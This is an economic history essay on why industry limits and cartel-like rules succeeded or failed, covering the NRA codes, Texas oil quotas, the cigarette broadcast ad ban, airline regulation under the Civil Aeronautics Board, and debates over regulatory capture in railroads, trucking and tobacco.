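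In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the code system unconstitutional in *Schechter*, a case about Brooklyn poultry dealers. It held that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power and that the federal government could not regulate the dealers' local business. The government then dropped the many prosecutions still pending. Compliance with the codes had already been falling for over a year, and most of the decline came before the ruling.

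### Why some codes worked better than others

The codes also differed, so economists can compare hundreds of attempts at the same thing. Success in these studies usually means less output, higher prices or bigger profits, so a successful code was often bad for customers.

Alexander (1997) argues in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration* that differences between firms caused much of the trouble. In some industries, she argues, a majority of small, high-cost firms imposed codes on their more efficient competitors, wrongly believing that the NRA would enforce them. Suppose one company can make a pound of macaroni for 8 cents and another for 10. A minimum price of 11 cents protects the second company by stopping the first from undercutting it. In the actual macaroni industry, the head of the code authority spent 1934 pleading with the government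 to prosecute large firms for alleged price violations. By January 1935 he was reporting that most members no longer trusted his assurances about enforcement.

Alexander also used census data to test whether the same thing happened in other industries. Industries with greater differences in cost had smaller gains in profit. She had no direct measure of cost differences, so she used the change in average factory size between 1929 and 1933, and called the test "very rough". Her macaroni case is better evidence, though it covers only one industry.

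The macaroni code had some success. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, examined census records from individual macaroni plants. The gap between prices and costs did not change after the Act. But prices responded less to changes in cost, varied less between plants and persisted for longer, which suggests that companies were competing less. The compulsory wage increases may have absorbed some of their gains. The study suggests that firms can keep cooperating to some extent even when a code's formal enforcement is faltering.

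How well a code worked also depended on its rules. Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, compared codes using the monthly output of 66 industries. Output fell most under codes that restricted new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. More complex codes also did better than simple ones. But the filing rules stopped helping after the wave of violations in spring 1934. Filing can reveal cheating, but that does little good if nobody punishes it, and it may even show other firms that cheating is safe.

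Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, compared industries with and without codes and found no overall effect on profit margins. He suggested that many of the rules were unenforceable. Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries that already had a trade association were better at cutting output or raising prices, possibly because the associations helped write workable rules and watch for violations.

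### Why the oil quotas outlasted the codes

The Connally Act differed from the NRA in the chance of being punished and in the power to seize the oil, which took away the profit on top of any fine. The size of the penalty explains little. The NRA could seek $500 for each day of a violation, so four days of cheating carried the same maximum fine as an offence under the Connally Act, and both laws allowed up to six months in prison.

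Similar firms cooperated more easily, but this does not explain why oil did better in the end, since few industries had a more unequal mix of firms than East Texas. In oil, the cheats were mostly small producers, who gained by draining oil from under their neighbours' land, while under the codes Alexander describes they were efficient firms, which gained by undercutting their rivals. In both cases, the firms that resisted the limit were those that expected to do well in the race. Differences between firms seem to determine how much enforcement a limit needs, which in East Texas was a great deal.

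Barrels are easier to measure than the "reasonable cost" of fishing tackle, and Taylor's results on quotas and capacity suggest that simple quantities make better limits. But easy measurement didn't stop hot oil from pouring out of Texas in 1931, when inspectors were taking bribes and judges were suspending the rules. Formula One's auditors examine the accounts of only ten teams to enforce its cost cap, whereas the NRA had about 1,400 compliance staff for hundreds of industries.

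The two remaining differences, a chokepoint and a higher government behind the rule, seem to have mattered most. The Recovery Act allows a comparison because it contained both the industry codes and the first ban on interstate hot oil. Libecap and Wiggins describe East Texas as uncontrolled, except during the military occupation, until the federal oil code and the ban took effect in 1933. The industry codes had the same federal backing but still broke down the following spring. This suggests that federal authority was not enough without a practical place to check compliance. The comparison is only suggestive, because oil also had an easily measured limit and a state regulator already trying to enforce it.

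The chokepoint also needed a higher authority behind it, because the Railroad Commission had no power over oil once it reached Oklahoma or Louisiana, and the courts had repeatedly overruled it even within Texas. The federal system also had enough political support to survive defeat in court. Congress quickly replaced the oil ban after *Panama Refining*, but it never restored the general system of codes after *Schechter*. Texas had its own strong interest in keeping the quotas, because petroleum taxes supplied more than half of the state's income.

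Even this system missed some kinds of theft. Decades later, Time reported that investigators in East Texas, protected by 30 Texas Rangers, were finding case after case of operators drilling slanted wells to steal oil from under a neighbour's land. A shipping certificate could confirm that a well had kept to its quota, but it was little help in detecting where underground the oil had come from.

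## Does the race end, or move to what the rule leaves out?

Texas oil producers pumped above their quotas and manufacturers ignored their codes, but a race can also continue when firms obey the limit. American cigarette companies stopped advertising on television and radio in 1971, as a new law required. For forty years, American airlines charged the fares their regulator approved. Both industries kept competing for the same customers by other means. The cigarette companies saved money for at least a few years, while the airlines spent so much on extra flights and new planes that they earned only ordinary profits despite high fares.

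### Why cigarette companies offered to leave television

In the 1960s six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes, and they competed mostly through advertising. Doron explains in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* (1979) that the profit on a pack was about one and a half cents, so cutting the price by a cent would have cost a company two-thirds of that profit. A Philip Morris executive said that the main purpose of television advertising was "to switch people from one brand to another". The company had an obvious motive for denying that it recruited new smokers, but if he was mostly right, the companies were paying to cancel out each other's campaigns.

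The government then made the advertising race more expensive for every cigarette company. In 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Three years later the Federal Communications Commission applied its fairness doctrine, which required stations to air both sides of a controversial issue, to cigarette commercials. From 1968 to 1970, stations had to run one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. Doron values the free airtime at about $50 million a year. A company that bought more commercials won customers but also caused more anti-smoking messages, which hurt the whole industry.

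Those messages seem to have worked. Cigarette consumption per person aged 14 and over fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 1968 to 1970, compared with 1.6% a year over the whole period from 1964 to 1970. That implies a fall of about 0.9% a year before the messages began.

In 1968 the investment firm Smith, Barney estimated that leaving television and radio would raise the cigarette companies' earnings per share by between about 25%, for R. J. Reynolds, and more than 60%, for the smaller Liggett & Myers and Lorillard. In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the industry, told the Senate that the companies would stop broadcast advertising by September 1970, or several months earlier if broadcasters released them from their contracts. His one condition was an exemption from antitrust law, since a joint withdrawal might count as collusion.

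The cigarette companies wanted to stop advertising on air quickly. They turned down the broadcasters' proposal to phase out the commercials over four years, which would presumably have kept the anti-smoking messages on the air for longer. They also rejected the Federal Trade Commission's proposed date of 1971, but in April 1970 Congress banned cigarette commercials on television and radio starting on 2 January 1971. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to give free time to anti-smoking messages.

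Some members of Congress predicted this. Bob Eckhardt of Texas said that the bill would cut off debate on the hazards of smoking, and three other Democrats called it "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry". Most of the industry's opponents in the House still celebrated the ban as a victory.

### Where the advertising money went

Before the ban, broadcasting accounted for about 70% of cigarette advertising (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009, *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency*). The companies moved some of this money into newspapers and magazines, but their total advertising spending was $80 million lower in 1971 than in 1970.

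How long the saving lasted is less clear. Doron reports that spending over the next five years stayed well below its average for 1964–71. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, finds that it fell sharply and then passed its pre-ban level within five years. The two may define advertising differently. Qi had access to company records that tobacco lawsuits later made public, so the rebound is probably real. Using a model, Qi attributes 74% of the later increase to companies repeatedly adjusting their advertising to their rivals' and 26% to learning, presumably about how to sell cigarettes without television.

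By the 1980s the companies were spending most of their marketing money on payments to retailers, discount coupons and other promotions. Iwasaki and Tremblay tried to measure how much of this marketing was wasteful for the industry as a whole. For each year from 1963 to 2002, they compared what the companies spent with the estimated cost of the cheapest mix of labour, materials, equipment and advertising that could have produced the same sales. They based this estimate on what the industry had achieved in other years.

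| Period | Index of misdirected marketing (0 is best) | Share of total cost that was avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–70, before the ban | 0.24 | 20% |
| 1971–86 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1987–98, heavy promotions | 0.10 | 23% |
| 1999–2002, after further limits | 0.01 | 5% |

The best amount of broadcast advertising for the industry turned out to be zero, as one would expect if the companies had been in a race. Waste fell after the ban, rose once the companies were competing heavily through promotions, and fell again after a 1998 legal settlement with 46 states restricted outdoor advertising and other marketing. The marketing figures are more convincing than those for total cost, because when Iwasaki and Tremblay controlled for changes in demand and costs, the ban still had a clear effect on marketing waste but no statistically significant effect on total avoidable cost.

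### Did the ban help the companies or reduce smoking?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether the companies profited. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) used an event study, which looks for unusual share price movements when investors learn of a new rule, and concluded that the ban benefited the industry. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after 1971 and found that the ban had weakened competition. According to Iwasaki and Tremblay, he also found a significant rise in profits.

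But a later event study of the ban, Lamdin's *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (1999), contradicted an earlier one. Iwasaki and Tremblay read its results as showing no gain in share returns. Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimated the companies' market power from 1952 to 1984 and found that the ban had reduced it. Share prices are a weak test here because Smith, Barney's clients had read about the likely gains in 1968, well before Congress acted. The before-and-after comparisons are also weak, because the industry was changing in other ways. On balance, the companies probably did gain, at least at first.

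Doron argues that the ban also protected the six cigarette companies from newcomers, because a new company could hardly build a national brand without television. Quebec's ban on advertising to children provides some support for this. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* finds that older cereal brands there gained at the expense of newer ones. But the six cigarette companies had almost the entire market before the ban, and Iwasaki and Tremblay report that concentration stayed stable throughout their forty years of data, so newcomers may have stayed out even without the ban.

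Total cigarette sales grew by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban. Doron compares this growth with the earlier fall in consumption per person, which exaggerates the change because the population was growing. Iwasaki and Tremblay's per-person figures rise slightly after 1971, then fall again. Johnson's *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (1988) reports that Hamilton (1972) modelled cigarette demand mainly from incomes and prices and concluded that the ban did not significantly reduce it. The ban was only a year old, so this conclusion must have been largely a forecast, but Bishop and Yoo later reached essentially the same one with a more complex model.

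Television commercials may have affected smoking despite these results. The ban took both the commercials and the anti-smoking messages off the air, and if the commercials had encouraged smoking while the messages discouraged it, removing both could have left smoking about where it was. The faster fall in smoking from 1968 to 1970 makes this plausible. New low-tar cigarettes also make the ban's effect harder to isolate, because they reassured smokers and were so mild that some people smoked more of them to get the same nicotine.

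Some of the money the companies gained came from ending a race that did smokers no good, and the rest came from silencing a health campaign, which harmed the public. A ban that kept the campaign's messages would have given the companies only the first gain. By 1979 the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly considering a version of this, in which the industry would fund anti-smoking advertisements.

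### How airlines got control of fares and entry

Airlines in the 1930s had much the same complaint as oil producers and manufacturers. Starting an airline was fairly easy, and the Post Office subsidised many of them through airmail contracts, so many small companies soon formed. During the Depression, airline executives and officials alike were eager to replace this "chaos" with government coordination, according to *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014). Officials also wanted a strong airline industry for national defence. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave the industry a regulator, which became the Civil Aeronautics Board.

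The Board let the sixteen existing national airlines keep their routes and never admitted another. Passenger traffic grew by about 14–16% a year over the next four decades, but mergers had reduced the sixteen to eleven by the late 1970s. The small local airlines that the Board licensed after the Second World War, mostly to feed passengers to the big ones, still had less than 10% of the traffic in 1978. Even an established airline had to show that its entry on a new route would not harm the airline already flying it. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90% of the passengers on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together carried that share on another 57.

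A 1934 law had aimed to stop airlines from overcharging. The 1938 Act also let the Board set minimum fares, and the Board shifted its attention to making sure airlines earned enough. It generally approved fare increases that the whole industry wanted and refused discounts. An airline with older, slower planes could not charge less than a rival with new ones, even if it argued that nobody would otherwise choose to fly with it.

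### Competing with empty seats

When every airline on a route charged the same fare, passengers chose by departure time, comfort and service. Airlines competed with meals, drinks, films, wider seat spacing and even flight attendants' uniforms. The Board tried to restrain some of this, for example by requiring surcharges for first-class and sleeper seats. But the law barred it from limiting the number of flights, on which airlines could spend the most. An airline with most of the flights on a route attracted an even larger share of the passengers, so adding another flight could be profitable even when existing ones were half empty.

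Douglas and Miller (1974), in *Economic regulation of domestic air transport*, argued that competing by adding flights was largely zero-sum, because an extra flight mostly took passengers from rival airlines rather than attracting new ones. They concluded that fare levels mainly determined how empty the planes would be and affected profits much less.

Suppose that 600 people a day fly a route at $100 each, in planes with 100 seats, and that a flight costs $5,000 however many people are on board. Daily revenue is $60,000. Airlines can profit from adding flights until there are 12 a day, which cost the whole $60,000 and carry 50 passengers each. Now suppose that the Board raises the fare to $125 to restore the airlines' profits, and the same 600 people fly. The extra revenue attracts three more flights, so each plane carries 40 passengers and profits are back to zero. The break-even point is

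load factor = cost per available seat ÷ fare

where the load factor is the share of seats with a paying passenger. In the example it falls from 50% to 40%, and the cost of carrying each passenger rises from $100 to $125. Real airlines did not always compete away every dollar, especially on routes with only one or two of them. But the Board did raise fares to help profits several times, and airlines responded with more flights and emptier planes. Economists called this the ratchet effect. By the early 1970s the average load factor had dropped below 50% for the first time under the Board.

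### What California's airlines did differently

Airlines that flew only within California were outside the Board's control. Until 1965 the state had no power over entry and did little to control fares, so these airlines could compete on price as well as service. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, compared them with the national airlines, and Borenstein and Rose quote a comparison of fares from 1965.

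| | California airlines | Airlines under the Board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach load factor, 1954–65 | 71.2% | 59.1% | Jordan |
| Turboprop fare on a similar distance | $11.43, Los Angeles–San Francisco | $24.65, Boston–Washington | Borenstein and Rose |
| Passenger-miles per employee, 1965 | 804,000 (Pacific Southwest) | 333,000 (national average) | Jordan |

The California airlines also fitted more seats into the same type of plane, usually 5–10% more, and kept old planes flying longer. Some of their advantage had little to do with the race. Pacific Southwest flew between a few airports and offered a single class, which made its workers' jobs simpler. The national airlines carried more cargo and ran far more complicated networks. California's routes were also unusually busy. But Jordan found that on the same routes within the state, the local airlines matched their schedules more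 closely to demand than the national ones.

GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977) estimated that fares nationwide from 1969 to 1974 were 22–52% higher, depending on the year, than less regulated airlines would have charged, costing passengers $1.4–1.8 billion a year. These figures assume that less regulated airlines would have filled 60% of their seats and fitted more seats into each plane. Using the airlines' actual load factors lowers the estimated saving to $1.1–1.5 billion a year, and using their actual seating lowers it to $0.5–1.5 billion.

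Passengers did get something for the money, since an empty neighbouring seat is pleasant and frequent flights save time. But according to Borenstein and Rose, studies that put a value on passengers' time found that planes were emptier than was worthwhile, except on fairly short routes served by a single airline.

The airlines made high profits only in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s, with low profits or losses before and after each boom. Yet their traffic grew by 12.7% a year from 1946 to 1974, they had no new national competitors, and Jordan thinks their fares were as much as 50–100% above what they would have been without regulation.

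### Agreeing to fly less

In 1970 and 1971 airlines were taking delivery of the first jumbo jets just as traffic was falling. American, TWA and United lost $131 million between them in 1970 and another $94 million in the first three months of 1971. The Board could not order airlines to cut flights, but it could approve an agreement among them to do so and exempt it from antitrust law. It had nearly always refused to let airlines discuss such agreements, preferring each to cut back on its own. In 1971 it allowed the talks, with its staff observing and a full transcript kept.

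*Environmental Benefits of Reducing Excess Air Transport Capacity* (Whitney, 1974) describes the three airlines' agreement to cut flights on four routes where planes were only 26–36% full. They aimed to fill half the seats in the quieter months and 60% in summer. Between New York and San Francisco, the off-peak schedule was to fall from 143 weekly round trips to 89. Opponents objected that the airlines would move the spare planes to other routes and disrupt competition there. The Board approved the agreement in August 1971, relying on the airlines' word that they would not do this on a large scale.

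When fuel ran short in October 1973, the same three airlines agreed to cut flights on twenty routes. Braniff, a smaller competitor, feared they would use the saved fuel to add flights on routes where it competed with them. The Justice Department opposed the agreements as anticompetitive, both before and after the Arab oil embargo ended, but the Board approved new versions in July 1974 by three votes to two. A federal appeals court overturned that approval in *U.S. v. C.A.B.* (D.C. Cir. 1975). The court accepted that the emergency had justified the first approval, but held that the Board had never properly tested its assumption that airlines acting separately would waste fuel.

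Jordan reports that the national load factor rose from 52.4% in 1973 to 55% in 1974. This is weak evidence that the agreements worked, because a fuel shortage would have forced airlines to cut flights anyway.

Meanwhile the Board had found a way to weaken the ratchet without limiting flights. After a long investigation of fares, it began to calculate them as if planes were 55% full, so that airlines could no longer count on higher fares to pay for emptier planes. In *The CAB's Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation*, Douglas and Miller, who had been expert witnesses in the case, welcomed the change but doubted that the Board would stick to it.

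Congress ended the system with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The airlines had opposed deregulation until they split over it. New airlines quickly appeared, and by 2011 planes were 83% full. Fares that year were about 26% lower than the Board's old formula would have set. According to Borenstein and Rose, the fuller planes could account for the entire difference if 80% of a flight's cost doesn't depend on the number of passengers. But fares adjusted for inflation had been falling just as fast in the decade before 1978, so deregulation isn't the only reason flying became cheaper.

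### What decides where the race goes

Firms use television commercials and low fares to win customers, and they still want those customers when a rule restricts one of these methods. Print advertising was apparently a poor substitute for television, so the cigarette companies spent less for a few years while they worked out what else to do. Airlines already had an excellent substitute for low fares in frequent flights. The Board's high fares also made each passenger worth more to an airline, and the extra revenue helped pay for competition in service.

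The alternative is to limit the result that firms compete for. The whiting companies did this when they divided up the catch, so a faster boat no longer brought in more fish. Jordan notes that the Board never assigned airlines shares of each route's traffic. If it had, an extra flight on a route would have added to an airline's costs without bringing in more passengers, and the race on that route would have stopped.

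But a guaranteed share of the passengers would also have removed much of the reason to be punctual or polite, and companies that divide up customers are usually operating a cartel. The whiting companies were dividing up fish, so they could stop competing without making anyone's service worse.

Limits on results have gaps too. Firms will race to do whatever increases their share, as East Texas operators raced to drill more wells when each well came with its own quota. If a limit leaves equipment idle, firms can also use it to race somewhere else. Pollock boats moved into the whiting fishery, and critics of the capacity agreements expected airlines to move their idle planes elsewhere too.

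Whether it matters that the race moves elsewhere depends on what the rule was for. Senator Frank Moss wanted the cigarette ban mainly to protect young people from television advertising that encouraged them to smoke. Because the aim was to keep them from smoking, it mattered that the companies later spent as much on coupons, and Doron reports that growing numbers of young people took up smoking after 1971. Child labour was different, because working long hours in a hot stove room harmed a child whatever else the potteries did to compete. A rule against one practice can be enough when the practice itself does the harm, but it is much less reliable when the harm comes from a result that firms can reach in several ways, as may be true of dangerously capable AI.

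## When does the rule end up protecting the firms that asked for it?

The ban on cigarette commercials also took anti-smoking messages off the air, and the national airlines got a regulator that never let in a new competitor. Companies sometimes want regulation for such advantages, but benefiting from a rule doesn't prove that a company wanted it for that reason. Almost any rule leaves some firms better off than others, and a firm can profit from a rule that also serves the public well. Economists and historians have argued for decades over whether American railroads wanted regulation for its advantages or profited from rules that also served the public.

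### Why an industry might want a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry can ask the state to give it money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries with enough political power would try to control entry, because a cash subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it.

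His example is the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. Voters put up with the more expensive policy because $5 billion spread over about 200 million Americans is only $25 each, which is hardly worth a campaign, while the refiners had billions at stake. A politician who refuses such favours makes determined enemies and gets little thanks from everyone else.

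Stigler thought small firms tend to get more than their share of the benefits of regulation, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959 the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. East Texas regulators made a similar concession by giving every well the same quota.

His evidence only partly supports his thesis. He tested, for instance, whether states licensed an occupation earlier if it was large or concentrated in cities, since both should give it more political power. The nine statistically significant results all fitted the theory, but more than half of the results for the eleven occupations were not significant.

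### How a costly rule can be profitable

A rule can also help a firm by costing its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive out a rival and hopes to recover its losses later. Raising a rival's costs pays off sooner because the rival cuts its output immediately, and it can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market.

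Suppose that a large firm sells 60 units at $10 each and that each costs it $7, for a profit of $180. A new product standard adds 50 cents to its cost per unit but $3 to that of its small competitors, who respond by producing less. If the price rises to $11 and the large firm still sells 60 units, its profit rises to $210. If the price rises by only 30 cents, its profit falls to $168. With its sales unchanged, the large firm gains if

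rise in price > rise in its own cost per unit

The price will rise more if customers have no good alternative to the product. Salop and Scheffman also describe a case in which a rule raises every firm's costs equally and still increases the industry's profits. This can happen if new firms cannot easily enter the market, customers keep buying at higher prices, and the rule adds more to the cost of an extra unit than to the average cost. So a firm may truthfully say that a rule will raise its costs as much as its rivals' and still expect to profit.

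The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often firms do this. It also allows for rules that are worth their cost. If a standard makes a product better, customers may gain even though they pay more.

Fixed costs are the simplest way for a rule to favour large firms. A safety test costing $10 million adds 10 cents a unit for a company that sells 100 million units and $10 a unit for one that sells a million. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman sees this problem even in rules that may do good on balance. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the bank rules that Congress passed in 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

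### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule that benefits a few firms can attract wide public support. Baptists object to drinking, so they campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply a public reason for the law, and a politician can please both groups by voting for it.

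Yandle developed the idea after he joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but he met industry representatives who did not mind expensive rules and occasionally worried that he would get rid of them. He also came to think that regulators had their own reasons to prefer such rules. For example, regulators told petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a limit for each whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. A uniform rule is easier to check and gives regulators fewer chances to make mistakes.

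The cigarette ban fits this pattern well, because many of the industry's opponents celebrated a law that was also expected to raise the industry's earnings. The potters fit it less well, because the same manufacturers played both parts. The R Street Institute, which prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, has applied Yandle's theory to the AI labs.

The theory is little help in judging whether the resulting rule is any good. If closing the bars on Sunday reduces drunkenness, the Baptists have got what they wanted, however much the bootleggers earn.

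### What it takes to prove capture

A theory under which firms may gain from almost any rule makes it easy to find capture everywhere. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. They think that a claim of capture should do three things:

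- say what the public interest is, in a way that others could show to be wrong
- show that the policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

They use this standard to criticise a well-known statistical study by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1987), who found that American workplace safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and on industries in the South. Bartel and Thomas called this predation. But a rule can hurt small firms because compliance has fixed costs, so the pattern does not show that anyone intended the harm.

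Carpenter and Moss raise a similar objection to an argument about the federal limit on cotton dust, which was set to protect textile workers. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied, and presumed that the firms liked the barrier it created for newcomers. They may have, but they may also have seen no point in fighting a popular rule after they had paid for the equipment.

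This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss some real cases, because companies do not usually write down that they want to harm the public. They think the airline regulator comes closest to meeting the standard in America, but they have doubts about the evidence even there. Engstrom (2013) is more sceptical, and argues that good evidence of capture by material interests is hard to find and that concentrated interests often lose.

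Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where an industry has made a rule worse but the public still benefits from it. The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising could be either, since its overall effect on smoking is unclear.

### Railroads and the end of the rate wars

In the 1880s, several American railroads competed for freight between Chicago and the big eastern cities, but many smaller towns had only one, so a railroad could be in a price war and have a monopoly on the same line. The railroads tried to control the competition through pools, which Glock's *Productive Railroad Cooperation* describes as arrangements to keep rates high and prevent discounts. The pools only partly worked, and rates between the big cities still swung widely.

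Large customers made it worse by demanding secret refunds, known as rebates, and threatening to take their freight elsewhere. A railroad that refused could lose the business, and one that agreed put pressure on all the others to do the same.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Act required railroads to publish their rates and keep them reasonable, and it banned pools. It also prohibited a railroad from charging more for a short trip than for a longer one that included it, over the same line and in the same direction.

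Historians had generally seen federal railroad regulation as a victory for farmers and other shippers, according to Harbeson's *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967). Gabriel Kolko disagreed, arguing in a 1965 book that the railroads had wanted regulation to protect them from competition.

A letter from 1892 is among the most quoted evidence for this kind of view. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Act. Olney wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the Commission would become friendlier to railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was only a prediction by an interested party. It does not show how the Commission behaved, and a letter written five years after the Act is poor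 evidence of why Congress passed it.

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, showed how both sides could be partly right. They concentrated on the rule that a railroad could charge no more for a short trip than for a long one. Suppose a railroad carries 100 loads a week at $5 each from towns with no other line, and another 100 at $3 each between two big cities. Under the new rule, it might charge $4 for both. The towns would save a dollar a load, and the big-city shippers would pay a dollar more.

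The rule also makes a price war more expensive. If the railroad cuts its big-city rate back to $3, it now has to cut the small-town rate too, which costs it another $100 a week. Each railroad therefore has less reason to undercut the others, even without a pool.

Rates did move this way after 1887, falling on short trips and rising on long ones. Gilligan and colleagues also studied share prices and concluded that both the railroads and the companies that shipped freight short distances had benefited from the Act. The railroads that gained most seem to have been those with many captive towns and little regulation by farm states. The share prices did not support the idea that the Act had helped railroads collude where they competed.

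Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, also found that the Act had raised railroad share prices. More surprisingly, the prices fell when courts restricted the Commission's powers in the 1890s. Investors seem to have preferred a stronger Commission, whereas Olney had valued it because the courts had already limited it. Prager takes the results as support for the view that regulation helped the railroads. They are good evidence that investors expected higher profits, but they don't show whether shippers lost, and shippers in small towns probably gained.

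Kolko's larger argument has not fared well among historians. MasterResource, a free-market blog, quotes the railroad historian Maury Klein as saying that Kolko's version of capture had been "pretty thoroughly demolished". Econlib criticises Kolko for treating a commission that could only publicise complaints as roughly equivalent to one that could set rates. It adds that a railroad operating across the continent might accept stricter regulation to have one set of rules. That seems to explain some of the railroads' support better than a plan to control the regulator does, though both motives could have been present.

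### The railroads' own law

The case for capture is stronger for the Elkins Act of 1903. The Pennsylvania Railroad urged Senator Stephen Elkins to introduce the bill against rebates, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The Elkins Act*. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 250 votes to 6. The law made both the railroad that paid a rebate and the customer that received it liable to punishment, so a railroad could now tell a powerful customer that a rebate would put them both in court.

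Small shippers had reason to welcome the Elkins Act's ban on rebates, since they had been paying more than their larger competitors. But the Act made any departure from the published rates a crime, including a general price cut, as Gordon notes in *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*. A railroad that wanted to charge less would have to publish the lower rate, which its competitors could then match. By late 1904, critics were saying that the Act had greatly reduced rebates and made collusion easier, according to dwkcommentaries' *Federal Regulation of the Railroads in U.S. President Theodore Roosevelt's Second Term*.

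The railroads' intent and their role in getting the law passed are clear. It is harder to say whether the public lost, because ending favouritism towards large customers was a real benefit, so weak capture looks like the best description.

Congress gave the Commission more power over rates in 1906, and the regulation that railroads had supported became less comfortable for them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Slow Train Coming?* argues that a century of regulation had nearly ruined the industry by the time Congress removed most of it in 1980. The institute campaigns against regulation, so it may overstate the damage, but firms that ask for a regulator cannot count on controlling what it does decades later.

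### How trucking closed its doors

By 1930 trucks were taking freight from the railroads, mostly on shorter trips. Every state soon limited truck size and weight, and some of the rules had little to do with protecting roads. Stigler found that Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train.

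Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail shipment travelled further and so faced less competition from trucks. For each extra 100 miles of average rail haul, a state allowed a four-wheel truck about 2,900 pounds more. The result for rail distance also held for six-wheel trucks, but the result for road quality did not. This is some of Stigler's best evidence, because it shows that the details of a rule can be predicted from who stood to gain. It also suggests that the public had some influence, since poor roads are a good reason to limit truck weights.

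The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 then put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission. A company needed the Commission's permission to operate, although those already in business could apply under a "grandfather" clause. Stigler's figures, which include bus companies, show what followed:

| | 1944 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| New applications since the Act, running total | 21,324 | 64,171 |
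| Carriers in operation | 21,044 | 15,923 |

Nearly 43,000 new applications arrived in those fifteen years, yet the number of carriers fell by 24% while the freight they hauled grew enormously. Mergers may explain part of the fall, and some applicants may have been existing companies that wanted another route. Even so, it is hard to see why the number of carriers would have fallen so far if anyone with a truck could have entered the industry. Stigler found no respectable argument for the restrictions based on economies of scale.

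Barring newcomers would not have been enough to keep prices up. A licensed company could buy more trucks, much as the airlines added flights, so Stigler thought truckers also needed price controls to earn more than a competitive return.

Truckers could sell their operating permits, and the price of a permit is a rough measure of how much protection it gives, since nobody would pay much for one the government hands out freely. The permits lost most of their value after Congress made entry much easier in 1980. By then, Yandle argues, the old system had become more expensive for the industry. Higher fuel prices raised the cost of roundabout routes and empty return trips, and people had moved away from the places the routes were designed to serve.

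Trucking regulation is a better example than railroad regulation of a rule that protected existing firms, at least in its effects. But the number of carriers and the value of permits do not show who intended that result. Railroads had their own reasons to want fewer trucks on the road, so some of the truckers' protection may have come from a competitor.

### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

Philip Morris, which made Marlboro and sold more cigarettes than any other American company, supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its rivals called the law a gift to the market leader. They had a point, because cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but newer ones needed the agency's permission. Limits on advertising also make it harder for a small brand to catch up with a famous one.

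Other parts of the law fit that charge less well. It banned most flavoured cigarettes but not menthol, the main product of Lorillard, which opposed the law. It also funded the new regulation with fees based on market share, so Philip Morris had to pay the most. And slowing the arrival of new cigarettes may be what a health regulator should do. A stable market share for Marlboro could result from capture, but also from a law that discouraged all the companies equally from competing for smokers.

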